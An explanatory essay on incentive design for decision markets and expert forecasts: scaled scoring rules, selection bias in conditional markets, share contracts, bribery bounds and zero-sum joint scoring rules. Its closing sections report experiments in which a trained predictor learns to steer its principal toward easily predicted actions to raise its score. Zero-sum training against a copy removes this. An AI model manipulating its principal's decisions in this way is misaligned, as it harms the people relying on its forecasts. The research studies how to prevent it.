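Suppose the firm has m actions and departs from the best-looking one with probability ε. If it divides ε equally among the others, each has probability ε/(m − 1). With ten launch plans and ε = 1%, each of the other nine has probability 1/900, so the firm multiplies the score by 900 whenever it chooses one of them.

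A decision market costs as much on average as ten ordinary markets at up to $500 each, so its average cost is at most $5,000, whatever the value of ε.

The largest payment does depend on it. If traders have correctly moved a plan's forecast from 50% to certainty and the firm then draws that plan, the firm owes $500 × 900 = $450,000. The next table assumes that the best plan is worth $1 million more to the firm than any other.

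| Chance of departing from the best plan | Score multiplier for each other plan | Largest payment | Expected loss from worse plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 900 | $450,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | $4.5 million | $1,000 |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | $45 million | $100 |

The expected loss is ε times the gap in value, and the largest payment is $500 × (m − 1)/ε, so cutting one by a factor of ten raises the other by the same factor. A firm that cared only about averages and could always pay would make ε as small as it liked, but the need to guarantee the largest payment limits how small ε can be.

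If a bank charges 1% of the largest payment for that guarantee, the firm minimises its total cost by setting ε at about 0.67%. It then guarantees about $670,000, and the bank's fee and the expected loss from worse plans are about $6,700 each. If the gap in value is $100 million, the best ε is a tenth as large and the guarantee rises to $6.7 million. The total cost rises from about $13,400 to $134,000. Because the cost grows with the square root of the gap in value, protecting a more important decision costs less in proportion to its value, provided someone can put up the money.

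In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues start from a fixed budget instead. For each action, they divide the most the firm could owe before scaling by the budget. The result is the smallest probability the firm can give that action and stay within budget. With $450,000, a plan whose forecast rose from 50% to 100% needs a probability of at least 1/900, while one whose forecast rose only to 60% needs at least 1/2,500. Any remaining probability goes to the best plan. If the required probabilities add up to more than 1, no decision rule fits the budget.

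Traders can also gain or lose large sums. An employee who lowers one inferior plan's forecast from 50% to 30%, and believes 30% is correct, expects to gain $80. But if the firm draws that plan, she will receive $288,000 if the launch is late or owe $432,000 if it is on time. She would have to deposit the $432,000 in advance.

She also now has a $720,000 stake in a delay. Random choice removes her reason to distort the forecast, but the scaling multiplies her incentive to interfere with the launch by 900. In an ordinary market, a $4,000 bonus for an on-time launch was enough to align every trader's incentives, but here the bonus for an inferior plan would have to be $3.6 million.

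### Carrying out a decision that looks wrong

When the draw picks an inferior plan, the firm gives up $1 million in value and may also owe $450,000. It could avoid both losses by ignoring the draw. If traders expect it to do that, the inferior plans effectively have no chance of being chosen, and the forecasts about them again go untested.

Chen and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle to using decision markets. In their example, a project manager chooses between two software developers and must be willing to hire the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior", because managers prefer faster developers.

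The firm doesn't need to announce the exact probabilities in advance. Traders only have to believe that every action has some chance and that the firm will scale the scores correctly. But the firm would take a long time to earn that trust. If it made one such decision a month with ε = 1%, it would depart from the best plan about once every eight years. Even after 100 decisions, an honest firm would have a 37% chance of never having done so, in which case outsiders could not tell it from a firm that cheats.

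The firm could sign a contract that makes ignoring the draw more expensive than obeying it. For the launch, the penalty would have to exceed $1.45 million. The firm's promise to obey the draw is believable when the options differ little and the choice comes up every day, as with two versions of a web page, because the firm then loses little from a random choice. The promise is harder to believe when the firm is choosing a chief executive, because few boards would let a lottery pick someone they expected to fail.

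### Moving the large payments to someone else

Most people who trade in prediction markets buy and sell securities instead of submitting probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a decision market with securities that pay 1/dₐ if the principal takes action a and the stated outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. Traders expect the same profit as under the scaled scores. The principal still has to choose at random, but different people bear the risk.

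In their numerical example, a trader using the logarithmic rule raises the forecast of success for one action from 50% to 88% and lowers it for another from 50% to 27%. With payments scaled to $1,000, the securities cost her $2,054, which is the most she can lose. Under the scoring rule, she could owe $1.29 million if the first action had a 1/900 probability of being chosen, was chosen, and then failed.

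The principal pays for her protection, owing $1.8 million on her securities if the first action is drawn and succeeds, compared with about $510,000 under the scoring rule. Traders can buy any number of securities on an unlikely action, so no deposit fixed in advance is sure to cover the principal's debts.

Wang and Pfeiffer show that other trades shift the risk of a large loss from the principal back to traders. Someone who sells one security on every outcome of an action leaves the forecast unchanged, collects a small sum now and owes a large sum if the principal takes that action. Outside insurers could make such trades to limit the principal's loss. They would only break even on average, so in practice they would want a fee for bearing the risk, like the bank in the launch example.

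### Scoring forecasts against a test

A principal can avoid random choices by paying a single adviser a share of the result or by scoring two predictors against each other. It can also score forecasts against something it will observe whatever it decides. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose using a private clue about one of the actions. The forecasters predict what the clue will show, and the principal scores them against it, then takes whichever action looks best.

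At the firm, the clue might be a trial run. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, a clue is positive two-thirds of the time if the action would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. An employee who gives a plan a 70% chance of success should therefore predict a 57% chance of a positive trial, and the firm can calculate the 70% from that prediction.

This weakens her incentive, because an error of 20 points about the plan becomes an error of less than 7 points about the trial, and the penalty under the quadratic rule falls to a ninth. With ten plans, the firm could pick one at random for the trial and keep its choice secret, which would cut the incentive by another factor of ten. It would have to multiply the scores by 90 to make up for both reductions. Its largest payment would be $25,000, compared with $450,000 for random launches at ε = 1%, and it would never have to carry out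 a plan it thought was bad.

The trial's result must depend on whether the plan would work, and it must not be wrong in the same ways as the employees. If the trial can't detect a flaw, an employee who knows about it gains nothing by reporting it. The firm also has to report the result truthfully. An employee who can tamper with the trial has a new way to influence her score.

If the principal has no clue of its own, it could get one from an adviser who receives part of the profit. It could also ask two people separately and reward them for agreeing, while using their answers to earlier, similar questions to penalise automatic agreement. Both variants fail if the people supplying the clue collude with the forecasters. In the simulations, learning agents trained with the basic version did about as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information.

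### Using uncertainty about other people's reports

A lender who asks villagers which of their neighbours will repay a loan has the same problem as the firm, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It is unlikely to want to lend to bad risks at random. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, avoid random lending by collecting all the reports at the same time. No villager knows what the others will say, so each has to allow for the possibility that the loan will go ahead whatever she reports. From her point of view, this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the random draw.

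The payments can still reward a false forecast. Suppose the lender makes every loan with at least a 60% chance of repayment and pays by the quadratic rule only when it lends. A villager who thinks a neighbour has a 50% chance of repaying earns nothing if she says so, because the lender won't make the loan. If she says just over 60%, the loan goes ahead and she expects to earn $480. The lender can fix this by paying her $520 when it doesn't lend, which is what an honest forecast of 60% would earn on average.

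If the lender's threshold is 30%, the matching payment is $580. But an honest forecast of 50% earns only $500, so the villager would rather block a good loan. York and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric rule whose curve is lowest at the lender's threshold.

That rule works when the lender has enough money for every good loan. When it doesn't, neighbours compete for loans, and a villager may again profit by steering money towards the borrower she has most to say about. York and colleagues adapt a method from auction theory here. They give each villager a payment that makes a loan worth more to her the more likely she thinks it is to be repaid, then charge her according to how her report affects the others. The lender must combine the reports using a weighted average. A first trial with 100 farm borrowers was under way in Uganda when they wrote.

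York and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues because it meets a weaker requirement. Chen and colleagues require honesty to be best whatever the final decision turns out to be, while York and colleagues require it to be best only on average, given what a villager believes about the others. If she is sure the others will all call a neighbour hopeless, she expects the neighbour to be refused a loan and has no reason to report accurately. The method also loses a useful feature of markets, which let people learn from earlier forecasts before making their own.

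### Conditional prices and causal effects

Even when every trader is honest, the price in a decision market may not show what an action would cause. It estimates the outcome in cases where the principal takes the action, and those cases may be unusual. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* list this "decision selection bias" as a potential problem.

For example, in Hanania's interview *Futarchy*, Hanson describes markets in a company's shares where trades are called off unless the board makes a particular decision about its chief executive. Suppose dismissal would always add $5 to the share price. The board knows whether the company is in trouble, while traders know only that there is a 20% chance it is. The board dismisses the chief executive 90% of the time when the company is in trouble and 10% of the time when it isn't.

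| | Share price if the board keeps the chief executive | Share price if it dismisses the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Sound company | $100 | $105 |
| Company in trouble | $40 | $45 |
| Price in the conditional market | $98 | $63 |
| Price if the board chose by tossing a coin | $88 | $93 |

Traders are right to price the shares lower on the condition of a dismissal, because they would infer from a dismissal that the company is probably in trouble. But a board that read the conditional prices as advice would conclude that the dismissal itself lowers the share price by $35.

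The bias disappears if the traders know everything the board knows when it decides, or if the board bases its decision only on the market prices. It can easily return if directors rely on private information or if traders suspect they will.

Elections raise the same difficulty. In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets forecast each party's share of the presidential vote for each possible Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003) argue in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* that Republicans could have used the prices to judge Bob Dole as a candidate. But if the party had been more likely to nominate Dole when its prospects were already poor, a low price would have reflected those prospects as well as Dole's appeal.

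Random choice also solves this problem, because a coin toss reveals nothing about the company. The board could agree to toss a coin in 1% of cases and let the bets stand only then. Each conditional market would settle once in 200 cases on average, so the company would have to multiply the payments by 200 to give traders the same incentive.

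## Paying advisers in shares and offsetting their outside interests

A firm that sometimes chooses at random can get honest forecasts for every plan, but it must occasionally carry out a plan that looks worse. If it only needs to know which plan is best, it can always follow an adviser's recommendation and pay her in a way that makes her want the best plan too.

Oesterheld and Conitzer study payments of this kind, which they call decision scoring rules. An expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, sees what happens and pays the expert by a rule fixed in advance. The rule is proper if the expert maximizes her expected payment by recommending the action that is best for the principal and forecasting its outcome honestly.

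Ordinary scoring rules fail this test, as they did with the employee who steered the firm to the worse supplier. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. With five outcomes and the quadratic rule scaled to $1,000, an honest forecast earns the expert $200 on average if she recommends the best action and $1,000 if she recommends the bad one, so she recommends the bad one.

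The simplest remedy is to pay the adviser a fixed share of whatever the outcome is worth to the principal. She then prefers the same actions as the principal, but she gains nothing by forecasting accurately.

### Selling shares at rising prices

The firm can also learn what the adviser thinks the project is worth by letting her choose the size of her share. Suppose the project earns $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It has a 60% chance of success under Plan A and a 50% chance under Plan B, so it is worth $6 million on average under A and $5 million under B.

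Once the adviser has recommended Plan A, the firm offers her any share of the project up to 10%, at a price that rises as she buys. The first sliver costs almost nothing. When her holding reaches 6%, the firm prices the next sliver as if the whole project were worth $6 million.

| Share she buys | Total price | Expected value of the share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125,000 | $300,000 | $175,000 |
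| 6% | $180,000 | $360,000 | **$180,000** |
| 7% | $245,000 | $420,000 | $175,000 |

She does best by stopping at 6%, which lets the firm infer that she values the project at $6 million. If she recommended Plan B, her best share would be 5%, and she would expect only $125,000.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule works like this. The payment has the form

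s(m, y) = f(m)·y − g(m), with f(m) ≥ 0

Here m is the expected value she reports, y is the project's actual value, f(m) is her share and g(m) is the price of that share. The share can't shrink as m rises, and the price schedule must be the same whichever action she recommends. If the project can only succeed or fail, the schedule in the table is the principal-aligned quadratic rule from the launch example with every payment multiplied by 250.

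As with principal-aligned scoring rules, the firm can learn only the expected profit. It can't reward the adviser for revealing the variance or the chance of a particular outcome. Suppose two plans were each worth $6 million on average, and a rule paid her $1,000 more for an honest forecast of the more predictable one. If the other plan were then worth very slightly more, she would still recommend the predictable plan, so the rule would not be proper.

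This limit applies only to forecasts of things her recommendation affects. If the firm will see a market survey before it decides, it can pay her by the ordinary quadratic rule to predict the survey's result. It can also ask her for a separate recommendation for each possible result.

### A small bonus for accuracy

A firm that knows its plans are far apart in value can still get a full forecast for the recommended plan, by adding the capped accuracy score of Boeken and colleagues. If any two actions differ in expected utility by more than Δ, the payment is

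U(a, y) + Δ·S′(r, y)

U is the principal's utility from action a and outcome y, and S′ is a strictly proper score for the forecast r of the chosen action's outcome. Both range from 0 to 1. If the adviser recommends a worse action, she loses more than Δ from the first term and gains at most Δ from the second. Once she has recommended the best action, she maximizes her expected payment only by forecasting its outcome honestly.

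If the firm gives her 5% of the $10 million project, for example, recommending Plan B costs her $50,000, because Plan B is worth $1 million less. A bonus that varies by less than $50,000 can't make up for that. But if the plans differed by only $200,000, the wrong recommendation would cost her only $10,000, and she might recommend the worse plan because it was easier to predict and so earned her a larger bonus.

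Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might know such a gap when deciding whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. The bonus still doesn't reward the adviser for accurate forecasts about plans the firm rejects.

### Several advisers

With several advisers, the firm can collect everyone's evidence and recommendations, take a majority vote and pay each adviser by her own decision scoring rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that each adviser then does best by being honest if the others are. They also prove that if an adviser's evidence could point to any conclusion about the actions, every mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium must pay her by a proper decision scoring rule.

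No adviser is therefore allowed to profit when the project fails. In an ordinary market, a trader who thinks the price is too high can bet against the project, but here an adviser who thinks so can only buy a smaller share.

The firm also can't pay advisers according to how much they change its decision. Suppose everyone favours Plan A and values it at $6 million, until one adviser discovers that it would certainly fail. The firm switches to Plan B, worth $5 million. Under the price schedule above, she expects $125,000, which is less than the $180,000 she would have expected if she had found nothing and agreed with the others. She still has good reason to speak up, because shares in Plan A would be worthless.

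Like principal-aligned scoring rules, this method pays people who add nothing. Ten advisers who all agreed on Plan A would expect to be paid a total of $1.8 million.

The firm has more freedom in how it pays an adviser who can no longer affect the decision. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert sometimes learns for certain which action is best, and the principal then always follows her advice. A second expert can't overrule that advice, so the principal can safely use the quadratic rule to pay him for forecasting the result.

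### The cost of outweighing an outside interest

If an adviser has no other interest in the decision and already has her information, her share of the principal's profit can be tiny. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, give a trillionth as an example of what earlier theories allow. The share has to be larger if she has something to gain from a bad decision.

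Suppose someone else will pay an adviser $50,000 if the firm chooses Plan B. Plan A is worth $1 million more to the firm, so a 5% share would earn her $50,000 more under A and leave her indifferent between the plans. With a slightly larger share, she recommends A. But 5% of a project worth $6 million costs the firm $300,000, six times the outside payment it is trying to offset.

The next table keeps Plan A at 60% and brings Plan B closer to it.

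| Plan B's chance of success | Gap in value | Share needed | Expected cost of the share | Firm's loss if it chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 million | 5% | $300,000 | $1 million |
| 55% | $500,000 | 10% | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| 59% | $100,000 | 50% | $3 million | $100,000 |
| 59.5% | $50,000 | 100% | $6 million | $50,000 |

The necessary share is the outside interest divided by the gap in value between the plans, so it rises without limit as the gap shrinks. If the gap is less than $50,000, even giving her the whole project wouldn't change her recommendation. But the firm also loses less by choosing the wrong plan when the gap is smaller, and below about $548,000 the share costs more than the mistake it is meant to prevent.

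The firm usually has to set the share before it knows the gap. If it gives her 9.1%, the share costs about $548,000, and she will recommend the worse plan only when that would cost the firm less than about $548,000. A smaller share would cost less but expose the firm to larger mistakes. The amount at which these two costs are equal is the square root of the product of the outside interest and the project's value, so it doubles when the outside interest quadruples.

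### Charging for the share

The firm can recover much of the cost by selling the adviser her share at a fixed price. The price doesn't affect which plan she prefers, because she pays it either way.

It does affect whether she agrees to advise. If she expects the firm to choose Plan B without her advice, she can collect her $50,000 by declining. So the firm must leave her an expected profit of at least $50,000, which means it can charge her up to $250,000 for a share worth $300,000. Charging the maximum lowers the firm's expected cost to $50,000, the size of her outside interest.

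But even under Plan A the project has a 40% chance of failing, and then she loses $250,000. An adviser with no savings can't pay this in advance, and the firm can't collect it from her afterwards. Economists call this limited liability, and it also applies to an adviser with money if the firm has no legal way to make her pay.

To outweigh her $50,000 interest, the firm must pay her $500,000 more after a success than after a failure, because choosing Plan A raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points. The table shows how the cost depends on what she can afford to lose.

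| Most she can lose | Her pay if the project succeeds | Her pay if it fails | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 | $200,000 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | −$250,000 | $50,000 |

Every dollar the firm can take from the adviser after a failure saves the firm a dollar on average. If it can take nothing, any payment based only on success or failure costs at least $300,000.

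Limited liability is also a problem when a project can lose money. If failure cost the firm $4 million, an adviser with a 5% share would owe $200,000. To avoid charging her, the firm would have to add $200,000 to every payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this problem disappears if the principal, here the firm, can always choose an option with no gain or loss.

An adviser who dislikes risk will also want extra pay for holding shares. *Principal and expert agent*, a working paper on experts who make risky decisions, shows that, in a precise sense, distorting the decision reduces the risk such an expert bears. A firm may therefore accept somewhat worse decisions to get a cheaper contract.

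A share can be the best contract even with limited liability. In a model described in a seminar abstract (Toulouse School of Economics, 2012), a principal knows only some of an agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst case. Under very general conditions, the best contracts are linear, meaning that the agent's pay rises in a straight line with the result.

### Cancelling a known interest

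If the firm knows the adviser gains $50,000 from Plan B, it can promise her $50,000 for choosing Plan A. She then has no outside reason to prefer either plan, so a tiny share is enough to make her recommend the better one. This costs the firm about $50,000 instead of $300,000, and the cost doesn't rise as the plans get closer in value.

Boutilier works out the general method for a principal who will see the outcome whatever he decides. In his example, a small-town mayor must choose between an outdoor ceremony in the park and a private banquet hall. Before choosing, the mayor asks for the chance of rain from a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner.

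Suppose the hall costs $4,000 and rain at the park would cost the mayor $10,000, so he books the hall if the forecast is 40% or more. He pays the forecaster by the quadratic rule, scaled to $1,000, and she gains $400 if he books the hall. If she believes the chance of rain is 30%, reporting 40% costs her $20 in expected score and brings her $400. Even if she is certain it will stay dry, reporting 40% costs her $320, which is still less than the $400 she gains.

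The mayor can remove this temptation by deducting $400 from her pay whenever he books the hall. In general, he pays

C(r, i) = S(r, i) − b(d(r), i)

Here d(r) is the decision he takes after forecast r, and b is her private benefit from that decision when outcome i happens. Her pay plus this benefit equals S(r, i). Boutilier calls C a compensation rule and proves that it makes honesty her best choice exactly when S is a proper scoring rule. The mayor only has to promise to deduct from her pay whatever benefit she gets from his decision, and he doesn't have to tell her in advance how he will decide.

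A deduction can make her unwilling to forecast. If her interest in the hall were $800 and she thought rain had a 50% chance, her expected score would be $500 and her expected pay −$300. The mayor could solve this by adding $300 to every payment. Her total would then always be at least the $800 she would get by staying silent if he chose the hall.

The cheapest rule that always persuades the adviser to take part pays her $800 if the mayor chooses the park and nothing if he chooses the hall. It gives her no reason to lie or to forecast carefully. The most the mayor might pay is the largest difference his decision can make to her.

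In the published version of his paper, Boutilier advises principals to consult experts whose interests are already similar to their own, whose outside interests are small, or whom they can require to give a forecast. He thinks organisations can often find such people, because employees usually have reasonably well-aligned incentives and outside consultants seldom have much at stake in a particular decision.

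Boutilier sees no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of self-interested experts, even if they all have the same interest.

### An interest known only within limits

Suppose the mayor knows each of the forecaster's private benefits only to within some amount δ. His deduction will sometimes be wrong, so he can't entirely remove her incentive to lie. Boutilier proves that she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. If the mayor always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, she can gain at most δ.

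With δ = $100 and midpoint estimates, this limits her misreport to about 22 percentage points under the quadratic rule. She might report 40% when she believes 18%, and the mayor would then spend $4,000 on the hall to avoid an expected loss of about $1,800. Since her penalty grows with the square of the error, he has to quadruple the payments to halve the largest misreport.

A misreport harms the mayor only if it changes his decision. Boutilier therefore suggests making the expected-score curve bend most sharply near the 40% threshold, which raises the penalty where a lie could change the decision. He also points out that lies near the threshold do little harm, because the two choices are almost equally good for the mayor there.

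For the $10 million project, the firm can combine a deduction or payment of this kind with a share. Suppose it knows that the adviser's interest in Plan B is between $40,000 and $60,000. It promises her $50,000 for choosing Plan A, which leaves her with an interest of at most $10,000 in either plan. When the plans differ by $1 million, a 1% share is enough to outweigh that remaining interest. The firm pays about $110,000 in all. With a share alone, it would have to give her 6%, or $360,000, to cover the whole interest.

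### Experts who take bribes

When the principal doesn't know an expert's interest, he can only try to outweigh it. Wüthrich and colleagues study a city that asks experts about the risk of a hurricane. They prove that if the experts have interests of their own and the city uses their forecasts at all, no finite budget guarantees an undistorted decision. As with Chan's audits, the gain from a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the penalty.

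Bribes are different because the briber has to find them worth paying. In the model, a construction company earns a fixed fraction of everything the city spends on flood barriers and can promise the experts a share of that income. The company must pay them that share on all the spending, including what the city would have spent anyway.

Even a small bribe that changes nothing therefore costs the company money. A bribe can also raise the city's spending. But the more the city pays for accuracy, the less an expert will exaggerate for a given bribe. If the city's budget is large enough, every bribe costs the company more than it brings in, so the company offers none and the experts report truthfully.

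If the city's spending rises in a straight line with the average forecast, the results of Wüthrich and colleagues imply that the following budget is enough:

β = 6vℓ²/(n·A)

Here v is the company's profit per dollar of spending, ℓ is how much more the city spends at a forecast of 100% than at 0%, n is the number of experts, and A is the least the city would ever spend. The budget quadruples if the city responds twice as strongly to the forecasts, and halves if there are twice as many experts.

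In their numerical example, the city spends between $30 million and $130 million, and the company earns 5% of it.

| Number of experts | Total budget that prevents bribery |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million |
| 20 | $5 million |
| 100 | $1 million |

The company could gain at most $5 million by bribing an expert to move the forecast from 0% to 100%. The budget per expert is 20 times that gain with one expert and a fifth of it with 100.

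The city's minimum spending matters because it makes an ineffective bribe expensive. If the city might spend nothing, A is zero and the formula no longer gives a finite budget. The result also depends on the bribe being a share of the company's income. A company that could instead offer a lump sum for one particular forecast wouldn't have to share its income from spending the city had already planned.

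To get the most from its budget, the city should concentrate the penalties for misreporting where its spending responds most strongly to the forecasts, much as Boutilier suggests for the mayor. Spending that jumps at some threshold is especially vulnerable. If experts have even a small interest of their own, the distortion can be at least a sixteenth of the jump, whatever the budget.

### Paying for research at an unknown cost

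Advisers may also need a larger share because their research takes time and money. If research costs the adviser $50,000 and would let the firm earn $1 million more on average, she needs 5% of that gain to cover her cost. The calculation is the same for a $50,000 outside interest.

In *Minimum-Regret Contracts*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that doesn't know what its experts could find out or what the research would cost them. They compare the company's profit with what it would earn if it knew everything the experts know about the available research, could direct them, and only had to cover their costs. The shortfall is the company's regret, and they look for the payment rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

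Suppose there is one expert, and the best research would raise expected profit by $1 million. If the research is free, the company's regret is whatever it pays her. If the research costs slightly more than her share is worth, she won't do it, and the company loses nearly all it could have gained.

| Her share of the gain | Regret if research is free | Regret if it costs just more than her share is worth |
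|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $100,000 |

The company minimises its worst-case regret by giving a single expert half the gain. With n experts, it should give each of them 1/(n + 1) and keep the same share for itself, which limits its regret to n/(n + 1) of the gain. Ten experts would each receive an eleventh, leaving the company with about $91,000 of a $1 million gain.

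Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment rule achieves this bound, including rules that reward forecasts. Choosing between projects at random doesn't improve the bound. The company has to give away so much because, as far as it knows, any one of the ten might be the only person able to do the research.

The company can keep more if it knows that all the experts have access to the same evidence at the same cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that, in any set of findings, either the company could do without at least one or losing any one would make the rest worthless. Under these assumptions, the best shares for ten experts range from about 25% for the first to 2.5% for the tenth, and the company keeps about $255,000.

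These shares are unequal even though the experts are identical. Research that needs all ten experts is worth doing only if each part costs less than a tenth of the gain, so the company never needs to give all ten a large share. Research that needs only one expert can be worth doing even if that expert's work costs much more, so it makes sense to give one person a large share.

With more than one expert, these guarantees hold only if the experts coordinate well. If their findings are useful only in combination, each may do nothing because she expects the others to do nothing. The model also assumes that the experts know each other's costs, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider only approximately realistic.

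## Scoring two predictors against each other

An adviser who holds a share of a project has reason to name the best plan and say what it is worth, but not to say how likely each outcome is. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that a firm can get the full forecast for the plan it chooses from two predictors who know the same things.

Both predictors forecast the result of every plan, and neither sees the other's answers. The firm picks a plan and waits for the outcome. It then applies an ordinary proper scoring rule to the two forecasts for that plan and pays the first predictor

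S(r₁, i) − S(r₂, i)

The firm pays each predictor its own score minus the other's, so the payments sum to zero. With more than two predictors, the firm subtracts the average score of the others. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) had already designed payments of this kind for bets and surveys in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Hudson uses them for forecasts that guide a decision.

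In the earlier example, an employee earned $240 more by steering the firm to a worse supplier. Suppose a colleague also knows that the current supplier gives a 70% chance of an on-time launch and the new one 10%. Both employees report 10% for the new supplier. If their forecasts for the current one differ, the firm believes the higher one.

| Forecasts for the current supplier | Supplier the firm chooses | Expected scores | Expected payments |
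|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | Current | $580 and $580 | $0 and $0 |
| 0% and 70% | Current | −$400 and $580 | −$980 and $980 |
| 0% and 0% | New | $820 and $820 | $0 and $0 |

A launch with the new supplier is easier for both employees to predict, so if both lie, each score rises by $240 and the difference between them stays at zero. Either employee could instead collect $980 by telling the truth while the other lies.

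A trader in a decision market can profit by steering the firm to the plan where the previous forecast is most wrong, but a predictor scored against an equally informed rival has no such plan to steer toward.

In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A lone predictor who gives a single number scores best by predicting exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care. If the hospital asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, the predictor does best by claiming that extra care would make death more likely. Under the quadratic rule, this claim earns $820, while honest forecasts earn $680. Two predictors with the same information, scored against each other, would gain nothing by making this claim together.

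### Which decision rules keep predictors honest

Hudson proves that if the firm always believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, it chooses the best plan in every equilibrium, and both predictors forecast that plan honestly. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which neither predictor can gain by changing only its own.

The proof rules out two kinds of lie. If both employees forecast too low a figure for the best supplier, as in the last row of the table, one can profit by correcting the forecast. If both forecast too high a figure for the new supplier, say 90%, one can report the true 10% and earn $1,280, because the other's forecast still makes the firm switch.

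A firm that is reluctant to ignore the gloomier forecast can average the two instead, provided that its preferences satisfy independence. This means that mixing each of two options with the same third option does not change which one the firm prefers. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets this condition.

Averaging the predictions can fail when there are three predictors. Suppose the current supplier's chance is 70% and the new one's is 60%, but all three employees report 0% for the current supplier and 60% for the new one. An employee who changes her report alone can raise the current supplier's average to at most 33% and lower the new supplier's only to 40%. The firm switches to the new supplier whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by telling the truth.

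Two employees acting together could fix this. If both report 70% for the current supplier and 0% for the new one, the firm keeps the current supplier and each expects to earn $490 at the third's expense. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, therefore proves the result for any number of predictors in strong equilibria, where no group can gain by changing its reports together. The firm could also pick one predictor at random and follow her forecasts. A predictor who alone tells the truth then has some chance of determining which plan the firm chooses, and in equilibrium the firm still always chooses the best one.

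Forecasts for rejected plans can still be wrong, within limits. Suppose again that the true chances are 70% for the current supplier and 60% for the new one, and that both employees put the new supplier at 30%. If the firm believes the more favourable forecast, one employee can raise hers to just over 70%. The firm switches, and she earns about $160 because her forecast is off by 10 points and her colleague's by 30. If their shared error were less than 10 points, neither could profit this way. For a supplier with a true chance of 10%, the shared error could be almost 60 points before either could profit, so the firm learns much more about the close alternatives than about the bad ones.

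To get honest forecasts for every plan, the firm can use what Hudson calls a disagreement-seeking rule. The firm chooses a plan the predictors disagree about or, if there is none, the plan that looks best. If both predictors give the new supplier a 30% chance when its true chance is 10%, either can collect $80 by correcting its forecast, which makes the firm choose that supplier. In equilibrium, the predictors agree on everything and the firm takes the best plan. But if one predictor's forecast for a terrible plan is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the firm may have to carry out that plan.

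The firm can also choose at random among the plans it would be willing to carry out. Hudson proves that, under some conditions on how the firm chooses, the predictors forecast all those plans honestly. Unlike in a decision market, the firm can leave out disastrous plans and doesn't have to multiply the payments for unlikely ones, so no employee owes more than $2,000 under the quadratic rule. Without the multiplier, though, the incentive to forecast accurately is weak for unlikely plans. If a plan has a 1/900 chance of being chosen, a 20-point error in its forecast costs an employee about 9 cents on average.

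A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes, plans and predictors alike, so the principal doesn't have to write its preferences into the payments. Hudson proves that such a rule can guarantee the best choice, whatever the principal's preferences, only if it has this zero-sum form, apart from an added amount that doesn't depend on the predictor's own report. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers would have to build them in.

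### Training against a copy

Hudson tested the method on small simulated decisions with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and usually chose the actions that looked best given the forecasts, but sometimes chose others.

The training procedure took into account how a change in the forecasts would change the principal's choice, which gave the predictor a direct incentive to manipulate. If dₐ is the probability of action a, a lone predictor's expected score is

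Σ dₐ S(rₐ, pₐ)

Training can raise this sum by improving the forecasts or by shifting probability towards actions with high scores. When the predictor competes with a copy whose forecasts are r′, the sum becomes

Σ dₐ [S(rₐ, pₐ) − S(r′ₐ, pₐ)]

If the two make identical forecasts, every bracket is zero, so shifting the probabilities gains nothing. Only improving the forecasts helps.

In one version, the model competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model.

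The lone predictor became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. In both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept rising.

A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Training it against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive directly by ignoring how forecasts affect the choice. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and more completely than either method, and left the principal better off.

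In the 2024 version, Hudson guessed that dropout led the principal to try a wider range of actions. The 2025 version suggests that small differences between the predictors gave the more accurate one an incentive to get its action chosen. That incentive would harm the principal if one predictor always knew more, but dropout gives neither predictor a lasting advantage.

The results barely changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic rule, added more predictors or first trained the model on historical data. But the environment was tiny, and the predictors could not communicate or plan together.

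### The price of an equal rival

The payments cost the firm nothing, however many predictors it scores. Under the principal-aligned quadratic rule, each forecaster could cost it $2,000.

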